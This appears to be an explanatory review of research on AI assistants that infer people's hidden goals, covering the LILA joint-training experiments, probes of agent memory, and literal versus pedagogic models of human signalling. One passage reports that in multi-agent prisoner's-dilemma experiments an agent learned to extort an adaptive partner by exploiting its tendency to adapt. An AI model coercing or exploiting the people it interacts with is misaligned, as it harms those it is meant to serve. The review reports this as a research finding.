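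To find out what the agent remembered, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The probes grew more accurate as a round went on. They worked best on the agent that had trained with varied partners and could assign jobs, and much worse on an agent that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign jobs. So the agent needs both varied partners and a way to use what it learns about them. These results concern only the partner's abilities. Every partner wanted soup, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would infer a hidden goal equally well.

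In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player is tempted to exploit the other. The agents played half their rounds with other learning agents and half with players that had randomly drawn fixed strategies, and they weren't told which opponent they faced. The learning agents ended up cooperating. They ended up defecting when the researchers revealed the opponent's identity or strategy at the start, or trained them without the fixed-strategy players. Weis and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to cooperate because they had to work out who they were facing. The evidence is somewhat indirect, since the researchers measured how the agents played but didn't examine their memory, and training without the fixed strategies also removed a stage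 of pretraining.

In the same experiments, a new agent trained against a frozen copy of an adaptive player learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt. A shared reward removes the incentive for extortion, but only if the people who use an assistant actually share its reward.

### Which human model is missing

The simulated partners used in implicit inference are themselves a human model. They determine which actions the assistant expects from someone with a given goal, and therefore what it concludes from a real person's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues list Woodward and colleagues' work among studies that used human models based on reinforcement learning or planning, and warn that such models can differ significantly from real human behaviour.

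Woodward and colleagues trained their partner, so nobody wrote that human model by hand. Mon-Williams and colleagues picked their partners' speeds from a list, and Weis and colleagues drew their fixed strategies from a space they had defined. The agents in all these experiments adapt through memory, so implicit inference is compatible with entirely handmade partners.

Whether a model is learned or written by hand does not determine whether anyone can read it. A designer can read the rules of a hand-coded partner even when the assistant's memory is unreadable. A designer can also build an assistant that learns everything from data but prints out its guess about the person.

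### How it differs from related methods

Inverse reinforcement learning usually works in two stages. As *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes it, a system first estimates the person's reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to find good robot behaviour for that estimate. If it keeps only the likeliest goal, it loses the uncertainty. After lemon, plum, lemon, such a system would take a lemon even at a cost of 3 points for a mistake. Partner training has no separate estimate, and the assistant learns when to hold back because it has experienced the mistakes in proportion to how often they happen. (A Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning that keeps the full posterior would hold back too.)

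Imitation trains a system to reproduce recorded actions. A perfect imitator of someone who wants lemons would head for the same lemon as that person, but a helpful assistant would usually go for a different one. Imitation can still be useful for building the simulated partner.

The approach most similar to implicit learning uses a network with an explicit output that predicts what the partner will do. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) describes one for a competitive game in which two players with limited vision race for food on a grid. One network produces a map of where the opponent is probably heading, and a second network uses the map to choose moves. The first network's training labels are based on which food the opponent eventually reached.

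When both networks started from scratch, the prediction network's early maps were little better than noise. The second network learned to ignore them and rarely recovered. Petran and Edelkamp therefore trained the prediction network beforehand, on games between hand-coded players. A separate prediction is easier to read, but here it required another set of assumptions about how players behave.

### The case for training with partners

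Any assistant needs some account of how people's goals lead to their actions. Supporters of partner training argue that people are too complicated for anyone to write an accurate one. This seems right, although Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that a roughly correct account is sometimes good enough.

They then depend on the claim that training with partners who know the goal teaches an assistant to interpret those partners correctly. The mathematics supports this claim when training succeeds, and so do the results from Mikulik and colleagues' small tasks. The Minecraft result is a reason not to assume that training will succeed.

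We can conclude that the assistant will help real people only if we also assume that they resemble the training partners in the ways that affect what help they need. One objection is that someone who can't write an accurate formula for human behaviour probably can't choose an accurate distribution of partners and goals either. Woodward and colleagues, for example, restricted both players to physical actions in the hope that behaviour compatible with people would emerge, so their list of permitted moves rests on an assumption about people.

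The fruit example supports the objection. An explicit Bayesian model with direct and noisy types would also give 68%, and it would be just as wrong about the contrary person. The improvement from 90% to 68% came from allowing for two kinds of people, not from using a neural network. A fair comparison of how well implicit and explicit inference withstand a wrong human model would have to give both methods the same range of people.

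Training does remove some work. To apply Bayes' rule directly, a designer must calculate how probable each action is for every goal and type. Partner training only requires a program that produces the actions. It is easy to simulate someone who gets tired, forgets things, or searches several moves ahead and sometimes gives up, but it may be very hard to calculate the probability of each thing they do. Ortega and colleagues say this turns probabilistic inference into curve fitting, though they add that training can take a lot of resources. So the best reply to the objection is that, in practice, a designer who only has to simulate people can include many more kinds of them.

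Learning a policy implicitly also brings two new risks. An explicit model gives a definite answer for any behaviour to which it assigns nonzero probability, but a network's response to a history unlike any in training depends on how it generalises, as Ortega and colleagues point out. Its response to rounds longer than those it practised on also depends on how it generalises. Mikulik and colleagues show that networks trained on twenty steps still did well at thirty, but this is a mild test.

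The other risk is that an assistant trained to maximise average performance can do very badly with rare partners as long as it does well with common ones. Ortega and colleagues suggest changing the training distribution in response to the assistant's performance, for instance to make the assistant more cautious. That may protect unusual people, but only if the designer has included partners like them.

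### The cost to inspection

With an explicit model, a designer can see that the assistant assigns 68% probability to lemons and rates the person as probably noisy. In a trained assistant, this information is spread across the memory, if it is there at all. The memory of Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents consists of 128 unlabeled numbers.

Probes help, and designers can train them because they know the goal and type of every simulated partner. But a probe may find information that the network doesn't use. In the tasks with unknown payoffs, Mikulik and colleagues could often translate an untrained network's memory into the Bayesian quantities about as well as a trained network's. They suspect that a large random network retains almost all of its input. This could also be why Mon-Williams and colleagues' probes decoded partners' speeds better from the agent that had trained with a single partner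 than from the agent that had trained with many but couldn't assign jobs.

A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether behaviour changes. Petran and Edelkamp blanked out their prediction map after training. On the grid with densely placed food, the player kept its advantage over one trained without predictions, so the predictions had mostly helped it learn. On the sparser grid, the player relied on the map, though less when it could see farther. Without this test, someone reading the map could easily have assumed that it drove every decision. The test is simple because the prediction has its own input channel, whereas an ordinary recurrent memory has no obvious part to blank out.

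Good performance doesn't show what an agent has inferred. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against programmed opponents whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. After training on examples of good moves, a small model scored better as both hider and seeker against the opponent used in training. But on six recorded matches, its forecasts of the opponent's next move had a squared error of 0.131, against 0.052 for always answering 50%. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs were also less accurate than a constant guess. The model may have had better information than it reported, but then its reports are a poor way to check what it has inferred.

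Mistakes are also harder to fix, because there is no formula to amend. When a trained assistant misreads people who step away from what they want, the designer has to notice the problem from the assistant's behaviour, build training partners that act that way, decide how common they should be, and retrain the assistant.

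## Training an assistant together with a simulated person

Woodward and colleagues let their training partner learn its own behaviour instead of writing rules for it. They called the framework LILA, after the initials of their paper's title, and published it at the AAAI conference in 2020.

LILA was motivated by problems with the usual ways of telling a machine what to do. A reward is a single number, so it carries little information. A demonstration takes effort and may show more than the machine needs. People also often supply both before training begins, when they know least about what would help. Someone who wants a robot to unload the dishwasher may only need to point at the right drawer. But pointing only works if the robot has already learned what pointing means and what people tend to want in a kitchen. LILA's assistant learns this kind of background knowledge by practising many goals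 with a partner who knows the goal each time.

### The training loop

The simulated partner, which Woodward and colleagues call the "principal", receives the goal as an extra input and can reveal it only through movements the assistant can see. Agents with a separate message channel tend to invent codes that are hard to interpret. Woodward and colleagues cite earlier work by Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in which simulated agents learned to point, demonstrate and push using only physical actions. That work did not test the agents with people.

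Training repeats these steps:

1. A program draws 100 rounds, each with its own layout and goal.
2. It clears both players' memories and plays every round for ten turns. Each player makes the move it rates highest, except that 5% of the time it picks a move at random.
3. It compares each player's estimates with the rewards that followed.
4. It adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the errors.

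Woodward and colleagues repeated this 150,000 times (15 million rounds) for the versions with abstract shapes and 40,000 times for the version with fruit.

In the simpler of their two methods, each player has its own recurrent Q-network. With $i$ standing for either the partner (H) or the assistant (R), training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,t}\Big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q_i(o^i_{t+1}, a, h^i_{t+1}) - Q_i(o^i_t, a^i_t, h^i_t)\Big]^2.$$

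Here $o^i_t$ is what player $i$ observes at turn $t$, $h^i_t$ is its memory of the round, and $r_t$ is the shared reward. The brackets contain the Q-learning error, which is the gap between an estimate and the value that training moves it towards. The two networks share no weights and update independently. The partner can learn to be clear, and the assistant to guess the goal, only through the shared reward, because the formula doesn't reward either behaviour separately.

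Early in training, the partner can improve before the assistant does, because it sees the goal and can learn that collecting lemons earns points when the goal is lemons. The assistant can't see the goal, so a piece of fruit it picks blindly is as likely to lose a point as to earn one. Once the partner heads reliably for the right fruit, its movements indicate the goal, and the assistant can earn more points by remembering them. The partner can then change its behaviour again, because the assistant can now collect the fruit it leaves. Woodward and colleagues did not test whether learning happens in this order, but one would expect it to, given what each player can see.

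### Learning from images

In the fruit version, each player sees a small colour picture centred on itself, so parts of the grid disappear from view as the player moves towards an edge. Most training runs with independent networks collapsed on this version, and the joint reward fell below 0.1.

Part of the trouble is that each network has to predict rewards that its own agent did not cause. Suppose the assistant stands still and a point arrives because its partner picked up a lemon. On another turn, the assistant sees the same situation and stands still again, but the partner does something else and no point arrives. The assistant's network can only predict an average, which is wrong both times, and this noise hides the smaller effect of the assistant's own choices.

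Woodward and colleagues' second method therefore splits the estimate into three parts:

$$Q \approx V(o^H, o^R, h^H, h^R) + A_H(o^H, a^H, h^H) + A_R(o^R, a^R, h^R).$$

The shared value function $V$ uses what both players see and remember, so it can predict that a point is likely when the partner stands next to a lemon. Each advantage function $A_i$ measures how much worse a move is than that player's best move. $A_H$ accounts for the partner's move, so $A_R$ only has to account for the assistant's.

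$V$ depends on both players' inputs, which a program can read during training. Nobody can read a real person's memory, but the assistant can choose a move without $V$ because $V$ is the same whichever move it makes. It picks the move with the highest $A_R$.

The sum is an approximation, as Woodward and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats the effects of the two moves as independent. For example, if both players are next to the last lemon, they miss the point this turn only if neither takes it, and two separate terms cannot express that.

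The split reduced the failure rate somewhat, from 75% of runs with independent networks to about 64%. The failures also came sooner, after 5.6 hours on average instead of 9.7, which Woodward and colleagues count as a practical benefit because it wasted less time. The ten pairs whose results they report averaged 4.6 points with a standard deviation of 0.2, so none of them can have been in a collapsed state, and the fruit results describe only joint training that worked.

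### What the pairs learned to do

Woodward and colleagues trained ten pairs for each experiment and tested them on 100 rounds. In the first experiment, both players could see the whole grid. In one version the partner moved without penalty, and in the other each of its steps reduced the pair's score by 0.4 points. The table gives the average score per round, with the partner's and the assistant's contributions in brackets.

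| Assistant | Partner moves freely | Partner pays to move |
|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 4.9 (2.5 + 2.4) | 4.0 (0.0 + 4.0) |
| Trained with LILA | 4.6 (3.3 + 1.3) | 3.6 (0.4 + 3.2) |
| Same training, no memory | 4.1 (4.1 + 0.0) | 2.0 (0.7 + 1.3) |
| None | 4.0 | 1.2 |

When movement carries no penalty, an assistant can add little. The partner scores 4.0 without help, and if about half of the ten shapes are of the right kind, 4.9 is close to the maximum. The LILA assistant makes up two-thirds of the difference between those scores.

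The version with a movement penalty is a better test because the partner badly needs help. A right shape one step away is worth 0.6 after the penalty for the step, a shape two steps away is worth 0.2, and anything farther isn't worth fetching. The trained partner shows the goal with as little as a single step and leaves the rest to the assistant. If that step lands on a right shape, it also gains more reward than it loses. In another round that Woodward and colleagues illustrate, the partner never moves, and the assistant still collects the right shapes. Presumably it has learned that the partner would have taken a neighbouring shape if it were the right kind.

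Even without memory, the assistant earned 1.3 points when movement was penalized. This is probably because a partner who takes one step and stops is still there on the next turn, so the assistant can see the clue without remembering it.

The partner learned to take one step and wait without being programmed to, but the penalty Woodward and colleagues set for each step made this behaviour worthwhile. An assistant that has only met partners who move as little as possible might badly misread a person who doesn't mind walking and wanders about before choosing. Woodward and colleagues did not test this version with people, so it's hard to say how badly.

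The second experiment made movement free again but let each player see only the cells next to it, and placed the shapes around the edge of the grid. The assistant could no longer watch from a distance, so it learned to walk with the partner for two or three steps, until the partner did something that revealed the goal, and then went off to collect shapes by itself. The pairs scored 4.7, of which the assistant earned 1.9. Woodward and colleagues call this active information gathering, which seems fair, since the assistant uses turns to stay close enough to see.

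Some of the apparent following may be habit, though. The players in a pair tended to make their first move in the same direction every time, and that direction differed between training runs. An assistant with this habit doesn't need to see where its usual partner is going on the first turn, but it may move away from a partner it didn't train with.

### Asking and answering

In both of these experiments, the partner could be sure that the assistant didn't know the goal. The third experiment, on a tiny L-shaped grid with a single object, removed this certainty by letting the assistant see in half of the rounds whether the object was worth collecting. The partner didn't know which rounds these were and lost 0.1 points for each step it took, so volunteering the answer would often have lost points unnecessarily.

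The pairs learned to exchange something like a question and an answer. An assistant that lacks information about whether the object is good moves to where the partner can see it. The partner steps to where it can see the object. If the object is good, the partner takes one more step towards it, and if the object is bad, the partner stays still. The assistant then collects the object or leaves it.

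The scores fit this description. If half the objects are good and the assistant collects all of them, it earns 0.5 points per round on average. The partner loses 0.2 points when it answers for a good object and 0.1 for a bad one. It has to answer in half the rounds, so it should lose an average of 0.075 points per round. Woodward and colleagues report 0.5 for the assistant and −0.1 for the partner.

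This "question" depends on timing. In one of the illustrated rounds, an assistant that already knows the object is bad moves into the partner's view late in the round, and the partner doesn't respond. Woodward and colleagues conclude that a late appearance doesn't count as a question, and suggest that starting the agents at different random steps might prevent such habits. A person who hadn't trained with the assistant would have no way of knowing this timing rule. The pairs also trained and tested on the same rounds, because only eight were possible. The experiment shows that joint training can produce such an exchange, but not that the exchange would carry over to a new situation or partner.

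### Ten people and ten assistants

The fourth experiment used the fruit game and replaced the simulated partner with real people. Ten participants unfamiliar with the research were paired with the ten trained assistants. Each person played 20 rounds with an assistant and 20 alone, in random order.

| Players | Joint score | Person or partner | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated partner and assistant | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
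| Person and assistant | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Simulated partner alone | 3.9 | 3.9 | – |
| Person alone | 3.8 | 3.8 | – |

People did 0.4 points better with the assistant than without it, even though it had trained with only one partner, a neural network. The gain is small next to the differences between participants, but it was consistent enough within participants to be statistically significant at the 99% level.

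The participants were also told that the assistant was a trained neural network that "must learn the correct fruit from you", and they played ten practice rounds with it before the scored ones. They could therefore adapt to the assistant, for instance by making their first steps more obvious. The study shows that people who know they are teaching can work with the assistant after a little practice, but not how well the assistant would infer the goal of someone who was paying it no attention.

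### Reading the goal and working together

People with an assistant scored 0.4 points less than the simulated partners did. The cause could be that the assistant misread what people wanted, or that it knew what they wanted and got in their way. (The players cannot occupy the same cell, and they can waste turns heading for the same fruit.)

Woodward and colleagues separated the two by looking for rounds in which the assistant collected only the wrong fruit, which made up 12% of the total. In the other rounds, people and assistants averaged 4.7 points (2.8 from the person and 1.9 from the assistant), which is statistically indistinguishable from the simulated pairs. So the loss came from inference, and once the assistant had inferred the right fruit, it worked with people about as well as with its simulated training partner.

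The comparison slightly favors the human pairs, because it drops their worst rounds but keeps all of the simulated pairs' rounds. It also misses cases where the assistant identified the right fruit but took too long. Still, removing the bad rounds raises the assistant's contribution from 1.3 to 1.9, which would be hard to explain if poor coordination were the main problem.

The assistant raised the average score but did a lot of harm in the rounds where it went after the wrong fruit. The published averages imply that the pair scored only about half a point in those rounds, compared with 3.8 for someone playing alone, and that the assistant itself lost about three points. These figures are rough because the averages are rounded. They also imply that if the assistant went after the wrong fruit in more than about a fifth of rounds, people would do better without it.

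Woodward and colleagues attribute the mistakes to co-adaptation, meaning that the assistant had become too used to how its own partner communicates. In the terms used for explicit models, this is misspecification, because the simulated partner is the wrong human model. Woodward and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant can only interpret the kinds of behaviour that emerged in training, and propose training it with a population of partners as a remedy.

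Better training partners would not fix another kind of mistake. The project's website lets visitors play with a trained assistant and invites them to score as low as possible by collecting the wrong fruit. A visitor assigned lemons who keeps going for plums looks exactly like someone who wants plums, so a good assistant should help them collect plums.

### The missing comparison

One argument for implicit inference is that it is more robust to a wrong model of the person. LILA does not test this claim, because none of its assistants used an explicit human model. In the first experiment, Woodward and colleagues compared their assistant with one that knew the goal, one without memory, and no assistant. In the human study, they compared it with people and simulated partners playing alone.

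The part of such an assistant that interprets the person, at least, would not have been hard to build. To find the values that the Boltzmann formula needs, a program would have to consider every combination of 25 positions, ten turns and 1,024 sets of remaining fruit. That makes 256,000 combinations, which a computer can handle easily. The same people could then have practised and played with both assistants. Without such a comparison, it's impossible to say whether picking the wrong fruit in 12% of rounds is good or bad.

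Either assistant could perform better. The Boltzmann assistant would not have learned habits that work only with a particular partner, because it never trained with one. But in its simplest form it would model people as if they were acting alone, whereas participants knew that an assistant was watching and ready to help. The LILA assistant had at least trained with a partner in that position.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* comes closer to testing how much a wrong human model harms assistance, although only with simulated people. It compared assistance based on the correct human policy with assistance that assumed people almost always choose the best option, when they were still learning which option was best. The wrong assumption sometimes left people worse off than no assistance. The paper also trained recurrent assistants by reinforcement learning, so memory alone doesn't seem to protect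 an assistant much when it is trained with a simulated person who behaves differently from the person it will help.

### What later researchers took up

Other researchers were also replacing explicit belief calculations with recurrent networks around this time. A first-hand account on the forum LessWrong, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, describes a project in which the robot would have had to track a probability distribution over the person's own uncertain beliefs about what was rewarding. The POMDP solvers of the day performed very poorly on problems of that size. The team instead simulated the whole problem and trained a recurrent network by deep reinforcement learning, an approach the post describes as novel then and fairly standard now.

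The theory of two parties who learn by playing together has developed more slowly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. LILA's training has no such guarantee, and one would be useful because many of its runs collapsed.

Laidlaw and colleagues cite LILA as one of a few small-scale assistance games, which had around ten or fewer possible goals, small two-dimensional grids, and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. They kept the idea of training an assistant by reinforcement learning to help with a goal it cannot see, but replaced the jointly trained partner with a human model based on imitation learning.

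## Whether to read a person's actions as deliberate signals

LILA's simulated partners learned to make one informative move and wait, and its assistants learned to expect this. Joint training tends to push both players this way. An example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) helps show why. A robot watches a person walk somewhere and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed, already knowing that the pavement always is. If the grass is forbidden, the person takes the pavement. If it is allowed, both routes are equally good, and someone who only wants to arrive takes each half the time.

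Suppose the robot starts with even odds that walking on the grass is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 0.25/0.75, or one third. If the person walks on the grass, it rises to 1.

Now a simulated partner and the robot learn together from a shared reward. When the grass is allowed, the pair earns more in rounds where the partner walks on it, because the robot then knows that it can use the grass too. The partner therefore learns to prefer the grass. This makes choosing the pavement stronger evidence that the grass is forbidden, and the robot learns to treat it that way. The pavement then becomes an even worse choice for a partner who is allowed on the grass. If training goes well, the partner ends up always walking on the grass when it is allowed, and the robot treats walking on the pavement as proof that the grass is forbidden.

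The partner will signal as long as a better-informed assistant earns more reward than signalling loses. A designer can also build in signalling, as in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), where a teaching agent considers which goal it would infer from its own demonstration, and a learning agent practises inferring its own goals from its own behaviour. Pairing the two made the goal less ambiguous. But both agents were artificial, and it is harder to say what happens when an assistant expects signals from a person who isn't sending any.

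### Literal and pedagogic players

Milli and Dragan define four players, each of whom responds to the one before:

- The literal person, $H_0$, acts only to achieve the goal.
- The literal assistant, $R_0$, is a best response to $H_0$.
- The pedagogic person, $H_1$, chooses actions that also show the goal to $R_0$.
- The pedagogic assistant, $R_1$, is a best response to $H_1$. (Some papers call it "pragmatic", after the way a listener works out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.)

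The ladder can continue, with $H_2$ responding to $R_1$ and so on. In the grass example, when both routes are allowed, $H_0$ picks one at random and $H_1$ always picks the grass. After seeing someone take the pavement, $R_0$ assigns a probability of one third to the grass being allowed, and $R_1$ assigns zero.

To compare the four possible pairs, suppose the assistant has to state this probability, and its penalty is the squared difference from the truth (1 if the grass is allowed and 0 if not). The average penalties are:

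| | Literal assistant | Pedagogic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 0.056 | 0 |
| Literal person | 0.167 | 0.25 |

The 0.25 comes from the quarter of rounds in which the grass is allowed but a literal person happens to take the pavement. The pedagogic assistant then wrongly becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. When a literal assistant is paired with a pedagogic person, it makes the milder mistake of being less sure than it should be.

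### Solving for both players at once

Instead of climbing the ladder one step at a time, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, looked for a pair of policies that already fit each other. Their person follows a Boltzmann model, but the value of an action now depends on the assistant's belief $b$ as well as the state:

$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big).$$

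The assistant moves first in each turn, so the person can see $a^R$ before choosing. The assistant then applies Bayes' rule with the same formula to get its next belief, $b'$. The value of a pair of actions is the immediate reward plus what the two can expect afterwards. With $Q_t$ for the value at turn $t$ and $r_t$ for the reward, this is

$$Q_t = r_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[Q_{t+1}],$$

where $Q_{t+1}$ depends on the new belief $b'$ as well as the new state.

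These equations are circular. The value of an action depends on what the assistant will conclude from it, and that conclusion should depend on how valuable the action is to people with each goal. Fisac and colleagues look for a solution in which the values and the conclusions agree, working backwards from the end of the game. They assume that the person can tell what the assistant believes, and treat the person's mistakes about this as part of the noise in their choices.

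In one scenario from a simulated cooking task used to test the method, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn the person waits, although a pedagogic person who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a pedagogic robot infers soup. A literal robot sees the same moves but assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, so it doesn't infer soup and fails to make it.

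With four possible recipes, all equally likely at the start, the pairs cooked the right meal this often:

| Simulated person | Literal pair | Pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

When the person is fairly reliable, the pedagogic pair does far better. But the simulated person follows exactly the rule the robot assumes, and Fisac and colleagues don't report what happens when a pedagogic robot helps a literal person.

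### Which mistake is worse

Milli and Dragan proved that one kind of mismatch is never worse than the other. Let $U_{ij}$ be the payoff that person $H_i$ and assistant $R_j$ share, which can be the reward they collect or the accuracy of the assistant's inference. For example, $U_{10}$ is the payoff when a pedagogic person has a literal assistant. The theorem is

$$U_{11} \ge U_{10} \ge U_{00} \ge U_{01}.$$

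The proof takes three lines:

1. $R_1$ is a best response to $H_1$, so no other assistant does better with $H_1$. In particular, $U_{11} \ge U_{10}$.
2. $H_1$ does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does, so $U_{10} \ge U_{00}$.
3. $R_0$ is a best response to $H_0$, so no other assistant does better with $H_0$. In particular, $U_{00} \ge U_{01}$.

Line 2 is a weak assumption about people. It requires only that a pedagogic person's attempts to teach a literal assistant don't make things worse, which Milli and Dragan call an "improving response". The person doesn't have to be a perfect teacher. The proof doesn't depend on the task, so it covers every game in which the players share a payoff. It also holds at higher levels of reasoning, where an assistant one level above the person never does better than an assistant one level below.

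Milli and Dragan write that a pedagogic assistant with a literal person always does worse than a literal assistant with a pedagogic person. But their inequalities also allow a tie, for instance if neither player can affect the payoff.

A designer, however, chooses only the assistant. The theorem guarantees that the literal assistant has the better worst case, because a pair with the literal assistant earns at least $U_{00}$ whichever kind of person it includes, while a pair with the pedagogic assistant may earn less. The pedagogic assistant may still do better on average. In the grass example, its penalty is 0.056 lower than the literal assistant's with a pedagogic person and 0.083 higher with a literal one, so its average penalty is lower if more than 60% of people are pedagogic. In other games the threshold could be much higher or lower.

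### Whether the ranking covers jointly trained assistants

Joint training doesn't follow this sequence of best responses. Both networks start out acting more or less at random rather than literally, and they change together in small steps, so neither computes a best response to a fixed version of the other. If training still ends with a partner $H^*$ and an assistant $R^*$ that is a best response to it, two of the three inequalities hold with $H^*$ and $R^*$ in place of $H_1$ and $R_1$. The jointly trained assistant then does at least as well with its own partner as a literal assistant would, and it does no better with literal people than an assistant built for them.

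The middle inequality can fail, because nothing ensures that the partner's signals make sense to a literal assistant. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a blue or a red button, and the robot then fetches a blue or a red object. A pair does equally well whether it matches the colours, which seems natural, or crosses them, using the blue button for the red object and the red button for the blue one. Suppose joint training produces the crossed code, while literal people press the matching button. A literal assistant is then always wrong with the trained partner, and the trained assistant is always wrong with literal people. The two mismatches are equally bad, so the literal assistant no longer has the better worst case.

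*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for training agents in successive levels. An agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy had chosen them, but expects future play to follow the policy it is learning. If the fixed policy is random, the agent relies only on what actions directly reveal, and each further level reads more into them. *The Convention Gap* (2026) tested five levels, with each agent playing alongside a copy of itself. The average score rose from 21.09 at the first level to 23.45 at the second, but only from 24.05 to 24.16 between the fourth and the fifth. This suggests that reading more into a partner's actions helps when the partner expects it, and that most of the benefit comes in the early levels. However, *The Convention Gap* points out that an agent at one level isn't trained as an ordinary best response to the agent one level down,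 so Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't automatically apply.

For LILA, then, we can't use the theorem to work out how much worse an assistant does with a literal person than with a signalling one. We can conclude only that an assistant trained with signalling partners can't beat a literal assistant at helping literal people. This is consistent with LILA's assistants collecting only the wrong fruit in 12% of rounds with real people, though Woodward and colleagues had no literal assistant to compare them with.

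### Demonstrations from sixty people

Milli and Dragan reused data from an experiment by Ho and colleagues (2016) to test whether the ranking holds for real people. Sixty people recruited online moved through small grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants in the literal condition earned points only for their own moves. Participants in the pedagogic condition also knew that another person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. The pedagogic group was more likely to visit several safe colours, and some walked in loops over safe tiles, apparently to show that those tiles were safe.

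Milli and Dragan gave these demonstrations to two simulated assistants. The literal assistant used a Boltzmann model of people. The pedagogic assistant used a model in which people also value raising a literal assistant's belief in the true reward function. The settings for this second model were those that earlier research had found to match the demonstrations best. Each assistant picked the most likely of the eight reward functions and was scored on how often it was right.

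As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic assistant did significantly worse with literal people than the literal assistant did with pedagogic people. Surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic assistant was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic assistant was more accurate than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers didn't follow the model.

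One likely reason is that people differ in how pedagogically they act. In the pedagogic condition, the pedagogic model described only 70% of people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%. They also tried a model in which each person chooses each move pedagogically with probability $\alpha$ and literally otherwise. With the best single value for the whole population, $\alpha = 0.5$, the assistant was right 97% of the time. When each simulated person had the value that best fitted one real participant, accuracy again fell to 90%. The literal assistant's accuracy hardly changed in any of these simulations.

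Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this can't be the whole explanation, because even at 90% the pedagogic assistant should still have beaten the literal one. People must have departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pedagogic assistant's performance more. Milli and Dragan consider these departures the stronger reason to prefer a literal assistant, since nobody can list them in advance.

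The experiment is weaker evidence about assistants that work alongside people, because its participants gave complete demonstrations to an imagined human learner without seeing how the learner interpreted them. Someone playing the fruit game can see the assistant heading for a plum and intervene, which might compensate for many wrong inferences.

### Better predictions and worse inferences

Giving the pedagogic assistant a more accurate model of how people teach didn't improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan tested this by having it assume the mixed model, which predicted people's moves far better than either the literal or the pedagogic model.

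They show with a small example that better predictions can even lead to worse inferences. In terms of the fruit game, suppose nine people each make one move:

| What they want | Step towards a lemon | Wait | Step towards a plum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemons (3 people) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Plums (6 people) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model 1 matches these proportions exactly. Model 2 is right about people who want lemons, but reverses the proportions for people who want plums, so that two thirds of them wait and one third step towards a plum. We score each model by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the nine moves. Model 1 gets $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3 \approx 0.0033$ and Model 2 gets $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5 \approx 0.0008$, so Model 1's score is four times higher.

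Now score the inferences by multiplying the probabilities that each model gives to the nine true goals, starting from even odds. Both models get the goal right with certainty whenever someone steps towards a fruit, so only the three people who wait make a difference. Under Model 1, waiting is equally likely for both goals, and the score is $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. Under Model 2, someone who waits wants plums with probability 2/3. This is true of two of the three people, so the score is

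$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.148.$$

Model 2 therefore predicts worse but infers better. This holds with the correct exponent, 2. The paper misprints it as 3, which would make the score 0.099 and reverse the conclusion.

It works because both models start from even odds, although twice as many people in the data want plums as want lemons, and Model 2's mistake happens to compensate for this. If both models start from the true proportions, Model 1 scores 0.148 and Model 2 scores 0.128. The general point holds without this coincidence, because a model can predict a lot about how people move that has nothing to do with what they want. But the example also shows why it is important to check the assumed mix of goals before blaming the model of behaviour.

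### The case for expecting signals

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that a literal assistant has a serious fault of its own. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already stacked. The person will place one more, and then the robot will place the last. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. A tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns the pair a point and each wrong block loses one.

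Someone who wants the wide shape has to put their block at the side. A literal person who wants the tall shape puts it at the side half the time. If the robot's prior belief in the wide shape is $b$, then after a block at the side its belief is

$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because assuming that the person is more rational can't raise the robot's belief above it. For $b = 0.3$ the ceiling is 0.6/1.3, or about 46%. The robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its own block on top. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side. Whenever $b$ is below one third, the person gets the tall shape whatever they do.

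Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a related problem in their navigation experiment, where robots that assumed nearly perfect demonstrations lost more reward than robots that assumed moderate noise. If many goals have the same best path, a person cannot show a robot that assumes perfect demonstrations which goal they have.

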